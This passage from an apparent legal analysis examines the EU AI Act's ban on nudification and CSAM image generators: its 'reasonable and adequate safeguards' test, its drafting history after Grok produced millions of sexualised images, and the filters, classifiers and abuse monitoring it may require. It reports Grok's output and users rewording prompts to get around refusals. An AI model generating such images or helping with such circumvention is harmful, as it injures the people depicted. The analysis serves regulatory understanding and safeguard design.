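The judges also relied on recital 83 of the GDPR, which refers to measures to "mitigate" risks. They took this wording as a sign that lawmakers had not expected to remove risk altogether. A provider would want a court to read "sufficiently reduce" in recital 12 in the same way.

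The ruling did not excuse the tax agency. According to the European Law Blog (2024), a cyberattack does not automatically free an organisation from responsibility, nor does it prove by itself that the organisation's measures were inappropriate. A national court must first identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then check whether the measures fit those risks, examining how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice. An expert's report can help, but the court may not treat it as always necessary or as conclusive.

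If courts applied this method to image generators, neither a single nude picture nor extensive written safety policies would be enough to show whether the safeguards were adequate. Courts would also consider how severe the harm is, so they might tolerate fewer failures for child sexual abuse material than for images of adults, even though Article 5(1a) uses the same wording for both.

The comparison might also help interpret "reasonable". Before the Court ruled, an Advocate General gave it an independent opinion. According to SCL, a British association for technology law, the opinion called for a balance between the interests of the people whose data is at stake and the organisation's "economic interests and technological capacity". On that approach, a small developer's limited resources would be relevant, but they would not excuse a system with no effective protection.

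The judgment does not prove that the AI Act's wording would survive a challenge, because the Bulgarian court asked what "appropriate" meant and how to prove it, not whether the word was too vague to be lawful.

### Where the comparison may fail

The GDPR's binding text gives organisations more help than the AI Act's, which supports Frieth's position. Article 32 of the GDPR lists what organisations must take into account, including the state of the art, the costs of implementation and the risk to people. It also lets them use approved codes of conduct and certification as evidence of compliance. Article 5(1a) of the AI Act mentions only reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the rest of the explanation is in a recital that does not refer to costs.

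The required result differs too. The GDPR requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk", which leaves room for some failures, while "reliably prevent" is a stricter standard. A court could accept that no safeguard is perfect and still expect more from an image generator than from a tax agency's computers.

The failures also differ. In Bulgaria, outsiders stole data that the agency had collected for a lawful purpose, whereas an image generator creates the harmful material itself when a user asks for it. Its provider therefore has a weaker case for blaming a third party, especially if the user only had to type a sentence. An authority can also repeat the request hundreds of times and count the results, which a court cannot do with a data breach. After such a test, the provider can no longer rely on the rule that one incident proves little.

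The GDPR's burden of proof may not apply under the AI Act. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. But the Court derived this rule from three GDPR articles that make organisations responsible for demonstrating their compliance, and Article 5 of the AI Act has no equivalent. Article 5 makes the lack of safeguards part of the prohibited conduct, which suggests that the authority must prove that safeguards were lacking, particularly if the penalty is criminal in nature.

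The word "demonstrably" in recital 12 suggests that providers must prove their safeguards meet the standard, but under *Nilsson* a recital is a poor basis for a burden that no article imposes. In practice, who bears the burden may matter less than it seems. Once an authority has shown that a generator repeatedly produces forbidden images, a provider without its own test results will have little evidence to respond with.

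Any decision by the Court of Justice on these points will apply throughout the EU. In the Bulgarian case, it repeated its settled rule that a term in EU law normally has the same meaning in all member states, unless the law refers to national law for its definition. Providers may have to wait years for a ruling. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the first judgment on its security requirements came five and a half years later. At the same pace, the first ruling on "reasonable and adequate" safeguards would come in mid-2032.

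## How did lawmakers arrive at this wording?

The law has a safeguards test because the scandal that led to the ban involved a general-purpose system. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture, generated by xAI's chatbot Grok, of himself in a bikini. Users of his social network X then flooded Grok's public account with requests to undress women and children in photographs. In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

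Estimates of how many were sexual differ, partly because researchers counted different things. The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Its cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 as sexualised. The Center scaled this up to about 3 million images, some 23,000 of them probably showing children, in a table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The figure for children comes from only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

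In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined another 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, but point (ba) usually does not cover such pictures, so these numbers do not show how many of the images the ban would cover. A large share of the pictures that caused the outcry may fall outside the ban.

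European authorities already had some powers over X. They opened investigations almost immediately under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, according to Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. But the Digital Services Act applies to images that people share on a platform, so it does little about a separate nudifier app. The AI Act required a label on deepfakes, which does not stop anyone from making deepfakes.

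### The first drafts had no safeguards test

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the scandal, and did not include a ban on nudification. The proposal covered matters such as later deadlines, simpler documentation and stronger central enforcement (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On 18 February 2026, Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency, sent governments a draft for comment that also contained no ban.

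Spain and France each proposed a ban in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects replies from 21 governments. Spain called its proposal a "red line" and cited Grok. It wanted to ban systems that depict identifiable people in intimate, sexual or private situations without explicit consent, "with the objective, or the effect," of creating a false appearance. The ban would apply only if the result caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. France wanted to ban systems "designed to" generate sexually explicit content without consent, and systems designed to generate CSAM. It argued that criminal law mostly acts after the event and cannot keep such tools off the market.

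Neither version mentioned safeguards, and both would have been a poor fit for Grok. Spain's text covered effects as well as objectives, so a provider with excellent filters could have broken the ban if a harmful image got through. France's text would probably not have covered Grok, since xAI could have said that it had designed a general chatbot.

The final law's rule on intended purpose is close to the French approach. Its rule for other systems covers effects, as Spain wanted, but adds the safeguards test, so the ban can cover products like Grok without making every failure a violation.

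Other governments were more cautious. Ireland supported a ban but warned that careless drafting could have unintended consequences. Slovenia wanted to avoid duplicating existing law. Belgium backed Spain's aim as long as it did not delay the rest of the package. Finland opposed adding any prohibitions because they would complicate the negotiations and push adoption closer to August 2026. The high-risk duties that the Omnibus was meant to postpone would otherwise begin that month.

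Spain and France had pushed for a ban. The Cypriot presidency added one to its final draft, with support from Germany and Slovakia, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. The Council adopted its position on 13 March.

### Parliament's "effective safety measures"

Two parliamentary committees approved a ban on 18 March. In *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU*, the Greens/EFA group credits its own amendment for this. The committees' text, published in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), would have banned any system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It exempted providers and deployers with "effective safety measures" to prevent such images and "to avoid misuse continuously" after release. On 26 March the full Parliament voted for its version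 of the Omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. That version kept the exemption for effective safeguards, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

The Council's position also exempted well-protected systems. Unlike the committees' text, it expressly covered CSAM, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes both positions as limited to systems without adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" the output. The committees' text does not contain the word "reliably", so the phrase in the final law probably came from the Council.

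Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal on 6 May and announced it on 7 May. The agreed text already contained both "reasonable" and "adequate". It is annexed to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which the member states' ambassadors confirmed on 13 May. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) left out "adequate" on 8 May when it summarised the deal as banning the sale of systems "without reasonable safety measures".

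| Version | When would a general-purpose generator fall under the ban? | Words on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, February 2026 | If it has "the objective, or the effect," of creating a false intimate appearance, with significant harm at least likely | None |
| France, February 2026 | Only if its provider "designed" it for the forbidden content | None |
| Parliament's committees, March 2026 | If it makes the forbidden images and no exemption applies | "effective safety measures" |
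| Summary of the deal, May 2026 | If its provider sells it without protection | "reasonable safety measures" |
| Agreed text, May 2026 | If the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and protection falls short | "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" |

### What the changes suggest

The change from "effective" to "reasonable and adequate" seems to favour providers. "Effective" refers to whether the measures work, while "reasonable" also allows for what a provider can fairly be expected to do. A provider whose filter sometimes fails could argue that lawmakers deliberately dropped the stricter word.

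That argument is weakened by the phrase "to reliably prevent", which the negotiators also included and which means that safeguards must still achieve a result. No recital explains why the negotiators dropped "effective". They may have wanted a lower standard, or they may have just combined the Council's language with Parliament's idea. The Court of Justice can consult drafting history, but a court would give more weight to the final text than to a deleted word.

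The agreed text made a more important change by moving safeguards into the prohibition itself. In the committees' version, safeguards were an exemption from a general prohibition, and whoever relies on an exemption usually has to show that it applies. Moving them strengthens the case for putting the burden of proof on the authority, although the negotiators may not have intended this.

The negotiators also lowered the demands on providers after release. Parliament's wording included a duty "to avoid misuse continuously", which, taken literally, even a brief failure would breach. Article 5(1a) instead requires safeguards that "correct observed or reported misuse", so a provider that closes a loophole promptly is in a much better position.

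The final text has a simpler rule for deployers, based only on their purpose. The committees had proposed giving them the same safeguards exemption as providers, but this made little sense for a company that uses someone else's generator and cannot change its filters.

Lawmakers made at least one small edit to the recital after May. In the draft, measures counted as adequate if they "align with the state of the art". The published recital 12 refers to "state-of-the-art measures". The change is probably stylistic, but it gives some support to comparing a provider's filter with measures others actually use, rather than with what might be possible in theory.

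Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Members were voting on the whole Omnibus, so the abstentions are weak evidence of their views on the ban. The Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026), and the regulation is dated 8 July.

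Negotiators reached the deal in May, only ten weeks after the deadline for the governments' comments. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, argued in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure, because Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a regular review of the prohibited practices. Lawmakers cited the same article in a recital as a sign that the list was always open to change. EDRi's procedural argument is the stronger one, but a review would have taken time, and the apps were already in use. The haste may help explain why the negotiators settled on broad words and left the details to a recital.

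### Which criticisms did the final text meet?

In March, Seck and Maier welcomed a safeguards exemption because no technical measure can fully prevent forbidden images. But they objected that neither institution had said how much protection would be enough. Providers could each interpret "effectiveness" differently, so lawmakers needed to make clear when a system met the threshold.

Lawmakers only partly addressed this objection. Recital 12 gives more explanation of "adequate" than either March position did, but it still sets no measurable threshold.

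Seck and Maier also wanted providers to explain in detail how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, so that independent experts could check. The final text contains no such duty. A provider may have to show its evidence to an authority, but Article 5 does not require it to publish that evidence or let outside researchers test its claims. This omission is serious because the standard depends on measurement. The CSAM ban's red-teaming exception does not give outside testers a right of access either.

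They also warned that many of Grok's bikini pictures might fall outside both proposals, however harmful the pictures were. Lawmakers did not act on the warning, and recital 12 expressly excludes such partial nudity from the ban.

AlgorithmWatch's April policy brief came closer to the final text. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted the law to exempt providers with adequate protection, since any safeguard can be circumvented, and the final text adopts that principle. They also proposed judging a system by its functions, potential uses, objectives and training data, and Article 5(1a) has a similar list. Their brief uses both "reasonable safeguards" and "adequate safeguards", apparently as synonyms. The overlap does not prove that the negotiators borrowed from the brief, since Inside Privacy had already used "adequate" to describe the March positions.

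For misuse by others, AlgorithmWatch wanted to exempt systems whose safeguards users can bypass only "with considerable effort". Article 5(1a) provides a narrower exemption, based on whether the output requires significant technical modification. A user might spend an evening rewording prompts until a generator produces a nude of a colleague, which takes considerable effort but no technical modification. If the method then works for anyone who copies it, the provider may be responsible despite its filters.

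It makes sense to depart from AlgorithmWatch's proposal here. Someone may need hours to find a loophole, but others can then copy the finished prompt. A rule based on the effort of finding the loophole would excuse a provider long after it had become common knowledge.

Lawmakers adopted only part of the brief's demands for monitoring. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted providers or deployers to test their safeguards regularly and give users a way to report weaknesses. Recital 12 lists abuse detection and "notice and action mechanisms" only as measures that safeguards "could include". It adds that providers that keep control of their system, for instance through a website, could track and report misuse. Even so, a provider that offers no way to report problems will struggle to show that it corrects "reported misuse".

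The brief also called for apps to disclose which AI models they use, and for general-purpose tools to obtain consent whenever they edit pictures of real people, with exceptions for art and satire. The final ban contains neither rule. An ordinary photo editor can meet the safeguards test without consent checks if it reliably refuses to produce intimate images.

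## What guidance has the European Commission issued?

The European Commission has issued only draft guidelines on the nudification and CSAM bans. It published them on 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Providers can also consult the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which discuss general-purpose systems but predate both bans.

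In his article for Reclaim The Net that day, Frieth mentioned only the 2025 guidelines, so a reader could easily conclude that the Commission had written nothing about the new bans. But the draft does not refute his main complaint, that the law leaves "reasonable" and "adequate" undefined, because the Commission cannot add a definition to the law by publishing guidelines.

### The draft guidelines

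The draft covers only the two prohibitions that the Digital Omnibus added. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) describes it as an addendum to the 2025 guidelines. Techkoll is a Swedish news site that publishes AI-written articles after human review, so it is a weak source, but its description fits the Commission's statement that the new guidelines complement the existing ones.

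If the draft is an addendum, the general parts of the 2025 guidelines presumably also apply to the new bans. This would matter for private users, because those parts include the Commission's view that criminal activity is never purely personal.

In its press release, the European Commission says the draft guidelines "explain how the bans apply", but doesn't summarise their position on adequate safeguards, tolerable failure rates or open-weight releases. Providers have to read the draft for the Commission's view on these points, and the Commission may still change that view after the consultation.

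Early commentary focused on the ban and paid little attention to the draft. Jarovsky, writing for compliance lawyers on the same day, referred readers to recitals 10 to 16 of the Digital Omnibus for clarification.

In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Köver (2026) noted that users can get around OpenAI's and Google's blocks on requests for nude pictures, which leaves open whether those blocks are adequate.

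Köver also made two claims that go further than the wording of Article 5. One is that when a general-purpose chatbot falls under the ban, only the part that generates the forbidden content is illegal. This would be sensible, since the company could switch off its image tool and keep the rest of the chatbot online. But Article 5(1a) refers only to "the AI system" and does not divide it into parts.

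The other claim is that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has made a new system and is liable for it. The Act's definition of a provider supports this if the person then supplies the modified system commercially, but the original developer may also be responsible if the safeguards were easy to remove. Final guidelines could usefully confirm or correct both claims.

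### What the 2025 guidelines contribute

The Commission wrote the 2025 guidelines for the Act's original eight prohibitions, so they contain no examples of adequate protection against nudification. Their most useful passage for an image generator concerns general-purpose systems. The Commission considers that providers should not supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be used, in a way that Article 5 prohibits. It expects them to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate for the particular system. It also expects them to forbid prohibited uses in their terms of use and to give deployers suitable instructions.

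This is close to the safeguards test that lawmakers adopted a year later. Under both texts, a provider can be responsible for misuse it did not intend, but only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The 2025 guidelines therefore gave providers of photo editors early notice of the Commission's general approach, although nudification was not yet on the list of prohibited practices.

The passage also helps explain "reasonable", which recital 12 barely does. If a reasonable safeguard is feasible and proportionate, a provider can argue that an authority should consider what is technically possible, what a measure would cost, and how many harmless pictures it would block. The word "verifiable" matches "demonstrably" in recital 12.

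However, a provider should not treat the passage as a full account of its duties. The Commission accepted measures that "mitigate" misuse, while Article 5(1a) sets a stricter standard with the words "reliably prevent". Terms of use are much less useful here than for some of the original prohibitions. An employer that buys emotion-recognition software may well obey a contract that forbids using it on staff, but an anonymous user who wants a nude picture of a classmate will probably ignore the terms.

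### Why the guidelines do not bind courts

The European Commission has to write guidelines on the prohibited practices. Its consultation paper on the original bans traces this duty to Article 96(1) of the AI Act, which calls for guidelines on the Act's practical implementation. Under the same article, the Commission must pay particular attention to small companies and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when writing them.

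Both requirements are relevant to the safeguards test. Under recital 12, the adequacy of safeguards depends on state-of-the-art measures. The guidelines are an obvious place to describe those measures, which would help small developers most. The Commission can update its guidelines without new legislation, so it could describe better filters as they appear.

The Commission has a duty to explain the law but cannot change it. On the web page for the 2025 guidelines, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission calls them non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU. If the final guidelines accepted a filter that fails once in 100 attempts, a court could still find that it does not "reliably prevent" forbidden images, and the provider could not defeat that finding by citing the guidelines.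 Conversely, if the guidelines demanded more than Article 5 does, a provider could challenge a fine on that ground.

National authorities are not strictly bound either, if the Court of Justice follows its competition case law. In *Expedia* (2012, case C-226/11), the French competition authority had fined the travel company Expedia and the railway operator SNCF over a joint venture. The Commission had published a notice with market-share thresholds below which it would generally not act against an agreement. The Court held that the French authority could take the thresholds into account but did not have to follow them. By the same reasoning, a national market surveillance authority could be stricter about image generators than the Commission's guidelines.

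The Commission has less freedom to ignore its own guidelines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005, case C-189/02 P), a case about a heating-pipe cartel, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct. It may not depart from them in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. This would help a provider that faces the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. It would help most if the final guidelines contained specific commitments, because an authority can reconcile vague wording with almost any decision.

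### How much they matter in practice

Companies and authorities tend to follow Commission guidelines even though they don't have to. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the 2025 guidelines as direction for both the authorities enforcing the Act and the companies trying to comply with it. *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, called even a draft on another part of the Act a key interpretive tool. Law firms have some reason to stress the importance of such documents, since they earn money by explaining them. Still, an authority with few specialists would need a good reason to develop its own theory of adequate safeguards when the Commission has already published one.

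The Digital Services Act offers a stronger example. The Commission issued guidelines on how online platforms should protect minors, with a list of good practices that is neither binding nor complete. But it announced that it would use the guidelines to assess whether platforms comply with the law. Osborne Clarke's *Data protection and privacy regulation* concludes that they became a de facto standard of due diligence. A platform that departs from a key recommendation, for instance by not making accounts private by default, risks an official finding that it doesn't protect minors enough.

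The nudification guidelines could work in the same way. If the final version recommended checking both the user's prompt and the finished picture, a provider that checked only the prompt would need good evidence that its method worked equally well. The Commission did not say in its press release that it would judge compliance against the guidelines, but a provider would still be unwise to ignore them.

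### What a draft on the first day meant for providers

The Commission published its draft too late to help providers prepare. Providers had to plan their safeguards from Article 5, the recitals and the 2025 guidelines during the 131 days between the publication of the Digital Omnibus and the start of the ban. Some changes, such as blocking another phrase, are quick, but others, such as retraining a model without nude pictures or building a way to verify consent, can take months. A company that learned from the draft on 2 December that it needed a slower change was already subject to the ban.

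The Commission's timing for other parts of the AI Act varied:

| Rules | Commission's text | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | Guidelines, 4 February 2025 | From 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Draft before the duties applied | From 2 August 2026 |
| Main high-risk duties | Draft on classification, 19 May 2026 | From 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| Nudification and CSAM bans | Draft, 2 December 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |

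The guidelines on the original prohibitions were also late, by two days. But the Commission had begun asking for views on 13 November 2024 (ACM Europe TPC, 2024), 81 days before those prohibitions applied. The February 2025 text was also much closer to final, since the Commission had approved it and only formal adoption remained. Most importantly, the Act's rules on fines did not apply until August 2025, so companies had about six months to study the guidelines before anyone could fine them. Providers of image generators have no such period, because the rules on fines already applied when the nudification ban began.

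The Commission published its draft guidelines on the high-risk rules more than three months late. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the draft was due in February 2026 and appeared on 19 May. This delay did less damage because lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. Companies will have had the draft for at least 18 months when the first of those duties apply.

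The transparency duties are the most striking comparison, because part of them took full effect on the same day as the nudification ban. On 2 December 2026, the grace period ended for older generative systems that must mark their output as artificial. The Commission had released draft guidelines on the transparency duties before they took effect, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* reported. Jarovsky lists published guidelines, a code of practice, answers to common questions and three technical studies for the marking rule. A company that sells an image generator therefore had far more official help with labelling its pictures than with preventing forbidden ones, although failing to prevent them carries much higher fines.

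Lawmakers share the blame for the late draft because they agreed on the wording only in May and allowed four months between publication and application. The Commission would have had to draft, consult on and revise the guidelines within those four months, over the summer, to have a final version ready. It could still have released a rough draft in the autumn to give providers at least some warning of its views.

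Because the guidelines are still a draft, a provider that rebuilds its filter to match them may have to change it again when the final version appears. A provider that waits for the final version risks breaking a ban that already applies. The Commission's press release gives no date for the final guidelines, and nothing in Article 5 suspends the ban until they appear. Waiting is the worse choice for a provider whose system nudifies people on a plain request, since no plausible revision of the guidelines would make that system lawful.

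If a provider with good but imperfect safeguards follows the draft and records why, an authority would find it harder to call the provider careless, even if the final guidelines are stricter. A provider that ignores the draft can hardly claim later that it did not know what the Commission expected.

The consultation also gives providers and researchers a chance to influence the final text. For the original prohibitions, the Commission asked for concrete examples and problems before it had published a draft. This time people can comment on a draft, which makes it easier to point out a gap or an unworkable demand. They have 37 days to respond, including Christmas and New Year. A two-person developer or a small victims' organisation may not manage a detailed reply in that time because, unlike a large company, it can't assign lawyers and engineers to write one.

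## What must a provider do to comply?

A provider whose generator meets the other conditions in Article 5(1a) must have safeguards that reliably prevent the forbidden images, and must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Article 5 does not prescribe a particular filter or require the provider to register the system, get approval in advance or write a compliance file. The AI Act has such formalities for high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary photo editors.

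Recital 12 lists eight kinds of preventive measure, from cleaning the training data to handling complaints. These are only examples, so a provider may leave some out or use a method that isn't listed. News reports can make some measures seem compulsory. For example, Kitson (2026) wrote in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers need adequate safeguards, "including safe prompt design or abuse detection".

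The recital does not explain how any of the measures work. The most useful public descriptions are in system cards, in which AI developers describe a model's risks and protections. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers a model that can transform a user's picture, which is also the basic function of a nudifier.

### Measures built into the model

An image model learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures. Before training, the developer can clean this data by using software to find and delete nude or sexual pictures, and by comparing the files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies is worse at drawing them.

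The sorting software will miss some pictures, however, and a model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce CSAM even if every picture was legal. A developer that deletes only illegal images has therefore done too little to satisfy point (bb). A company that builds on someone else's model cannot clean the training data itself, so it can only choose a model whose developer has already done so.

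In refusal training, the developer trains a finished model further on examples of requests it should decline, until it also declines similar ones. This works best for chatbots, because many image models cannot answer in words and turn whatever text they receive into a picture. In ChatGPT, a chat model receives the user's request and decides whether to call the image generator. In the addendum, OpenAI (2025) describes the chat model as the first line of defence, since it can refuse to call the generator.

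Refusal is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, so a model may refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another. Refusal training in a chat model also gives no protection if users can reach the image generator another way.

### Checks on each request

Recital 12 does not define "safe prompt design and output controls", but the phrase probably refers to controlling what text reaches the image model and what pictures users can get back. A provider can add standing instructions to every request, such as "keep people clothed". It can replace the text box with a menu of changes it has already tested. It can also lock part of the picture, so users can edit the background but not the body.

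Written instructions fail whenever the model doesn't follow them. Menus and locked areas are much harder to get around, but they remove the flexibility that many customers want from an AI editor.

Runtime prompt guardrails check each request before the generator starts. The simplest is a list of banned words, which misses paraphrases and blocks innocent requests, such as an art teacher's question about a classical nude. A text classifier, software trained to sort requests into allowed and forbidden, handles new wording better.

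OpenAI has described several versions of this measure. In 2025, text or image classifiers could block the image tool after the chat model had called it. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card from April 2026, describes text classifiers built specifically for image safety. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, from September, mentions "safety prompts" that block suspect requests before generation begins. These are presumably instructions to a language model that judges the request.

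The main weakness of a prompt check is that the wording often isn't enough to determine whether a request is harmful. A request to change an outfit may be harmless when the photograph shows a shop mannequin and abusive when it shows a classmate. For Images 2.5, OpenAI therefore also analyses the uploaded image and the prompt together.

Providers can use content classifiers and filters before and after generation. An upload filter checks a photograph before the generator receives it, for example for nudity or for a person who looks like a child. An output filter checks the generated picture before the user receives it. Because it checks the picture rather than the request, it can catch nudity even when the user asked for it in coded language. Under Recital 12, providers should account for foreseeable circumvention, and a hosted editor with a free text box probably could not do that without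 an output filter.

In these filters, a classifier typically gives each picture a score, and the provider chooses the score at which the system blocks it. A stricter setting lets fewer nudes through but also blocks swimwear, statues and medical pictures. No classifier can determine from a picture whether the person in it has consented.

### Rules for users and detection of abuse

Usage restrictions include contractual rules and technical limits. OpenAI, for example, bans sexual deepfakes of real people in its usage policies. Such a rule mainly gives a company a reason to close an account. Technical limits, such as age restrictions and caps on the number of attempts, do more to prevent misuse.

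A cap on attempts can make a large difference. If a system fails once in 1,000 attempts and the provider suspends an account after ten, the user has only about a 1% chance of getting a forbidden image with that account. But the user may then open another, which is easy if the provider requires only an email address. Köver describes nudifiers that require only that.

Abuse detection looks for patterns across many requests. One refused request may be a misunderstanding, but 30 in an hour, all with pictures of the same woman, are good grounds for suspending an account. A sudden rise in prompts containing an odd phrase may show that users have found a loophole. OpenAI told reporters that Images 2.0 has ongoing monitoring as well as content filters, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

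This measure needs records, which can endanger people's privacy. A provider that stores every uploaded photograph to look for misuse will build a large collection of strangers' faces. Recital 12 requires monitoring to comply fully with EU privacy and data protection law. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* covers a joint statement in which 61 data protection authorities remind all organisations that develop or use image generators of their legal duties. A provider would be wise to keep brief records of refusals and delete most photographs quickly.

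Notice and action mechanisms let people report misuse so that the provider can respond. They are valuable when every other measure has failed, but they help only after the image has been made. They also depend on victims, who may never learn that a fake nude of them exists, let alone which product made it. Shultz and colleagues criticize the EU's current rules for leaving victims to find the images and file the reports themselves.

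### How many measures are enough?

The law sets no minimum number of safeguards. For an editing tool that accepts photographs and free text, one safeguard will rarely be enough, because each fails in different circumstances.

Suppose a prompt check misses one forbidden request in 20, and an output filter misses one forbidden picture in 20. If the failures are unrelated, only one request in 400 gets past both. In practice they are often related, since both checks may miss the same unusual cases. The provider therefore has to test the whole system rather than just multiply the two rates.

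Large companies' published practice also affects smaller ones, because recital 12 ties adequacy to state-of-the-art measures. OpenAI has described checks on the text, on the uploaded image and on the two together. A rival that accepts photographs but checks only the text would struggle to argue that its measures match the state of the art. It does not have to copy OpenAI's design, and an editing tool with a short menu of options may need much less. A system card doesn't prove that the measures in it are adequate, since a list of safeguards does not show how often they fail.

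### Why a consent box or an AI label is not enough

Many nudifier websites ask users to confirm that they have the depicted person's consent. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an investigation for the publication Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began to apply. The sites seemed to rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings. Indicator tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

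The picture showed no real person, so nobody could have given consent. It is more likely that the sites don't check consent at all than that they recognised the picture as synthetic and allowed it for that reason.

A checkbox does not block any images, because a user who lies gets the same picture as one who tells the truth. The checkbox is irrelevant for CSAM. A provider can still use one to warn users and to justify closing the account of someone who lied, but a system with no other safeguard does not "reliably prevent" forbidden images.

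Marking output as artificial in a machine-readable format meets a provider's duty under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, but not its duty under Article 5. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that missing labels carry separate fines.

The ban is about fake pictures, and neither Article 5 nor recital 12 makes an exception for those labelled as fake. If pupils pass round a realistic fake nude of a classmate, she suffers much the same humiliation whether or not the file is labelled. In the European Commission's press release, Virkkunen said that being transparent about such content "is not nearly enough".

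The marking rule is also less demanding for providers. Its text, which Jarovsky quotes, allows for technical feasibility and "the costs of implementation", while Article 5(1a) mentions neither.

Marking can still support the other safeguards. The Next Web reports that Images 2.0 adds C2PA metadata, which records a file's origin in a standard format. If a victim reports a picture that still has its metadata, the provider can check whether its own system made it. Taking a screenshot usually removes the metadata, so a picture without it may still have come from the provider's system.

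### Correcting misuse

Article 5(1a) also requires safeguards that "correct observed or reported misuse". Misuse is "observed" if the provider finds it and "reported" if someone else points it out. Under Recital 12, misuse includes circumvention of the safeguards.

Neither text explicitly requires a provider to search for misuse, but it would be odd if a provider could avoid this duty by never looking. For hosted systems, recital 12 also suggests "following and reporting methods for misuse cases". "Reporting" could mean that users report misuse to the provider or that the provider reports it to an authority. The first is more likely, because the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems. Other laws may still require a provider to report suspected CSAM to the police.

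The Digital Omnibus does not specify how quickly a provider must act. Shultz and colleagues criticise the lack of a fixed deadline for platforms to remove fake intimate images, and note that the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours. The 48-hour limit is only a rough guide for image generators, because deleting a picture is much easier than repairing a model. But a company that runs its own website can usually switch off a faulty function within hours, even if the repair takes weeks. An authority would probably expect it to do so when a simple method reliably produces nudes.

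When misuse is reported, the provider should find out which safeguard failed, repair it, and test similar requests as well as the reported one. Deleting the reported picture is not enough if the method still works, because other users can repeat it.

What a provider can do also depends on how it released the system, which recital 12 takes into account. The provider of a hosted service can change the filter for everyone, search its records for other cases and suspend accounts. If other businesses use the generator through an API, the provider can still fix it for everyone, but may need those businesses' help to identify the people who misused it.

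A developer that offers a complete system for download has no such records and cannot watch how people use the system. It depends almost entirely on outside reports, so it should at least provide a contact address that someone checks. When it publishes a corrected version, it should also withdraw the faulty one from its official page and warn people to update, without explaining how to repeat the misuse.

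### A worked example

Suppose a company with 12 employees runs a website for improving profile pictures. Users upload a photograph and type the change they want, such as a tidier background or a smarter jacket. The company built the site on an open-weight model that someone else trained.

The site has a lawful purpose, so the company checks the other conditions. Its staff switch off all safeguards, upload portraits of AI-generated adults and ask in plain words for a nude version. Most attempts succeed. The forbidden outcome is therefore foreseeable and reproducible without any modification, so the company needs reasonable and adequate safeguards.

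The provider did not train the model, so it cannot clean its training data. It looks for a model whose developer removed nudity from the training data, but finds that the available ones make poor portraits. It keeps its current model and records why.

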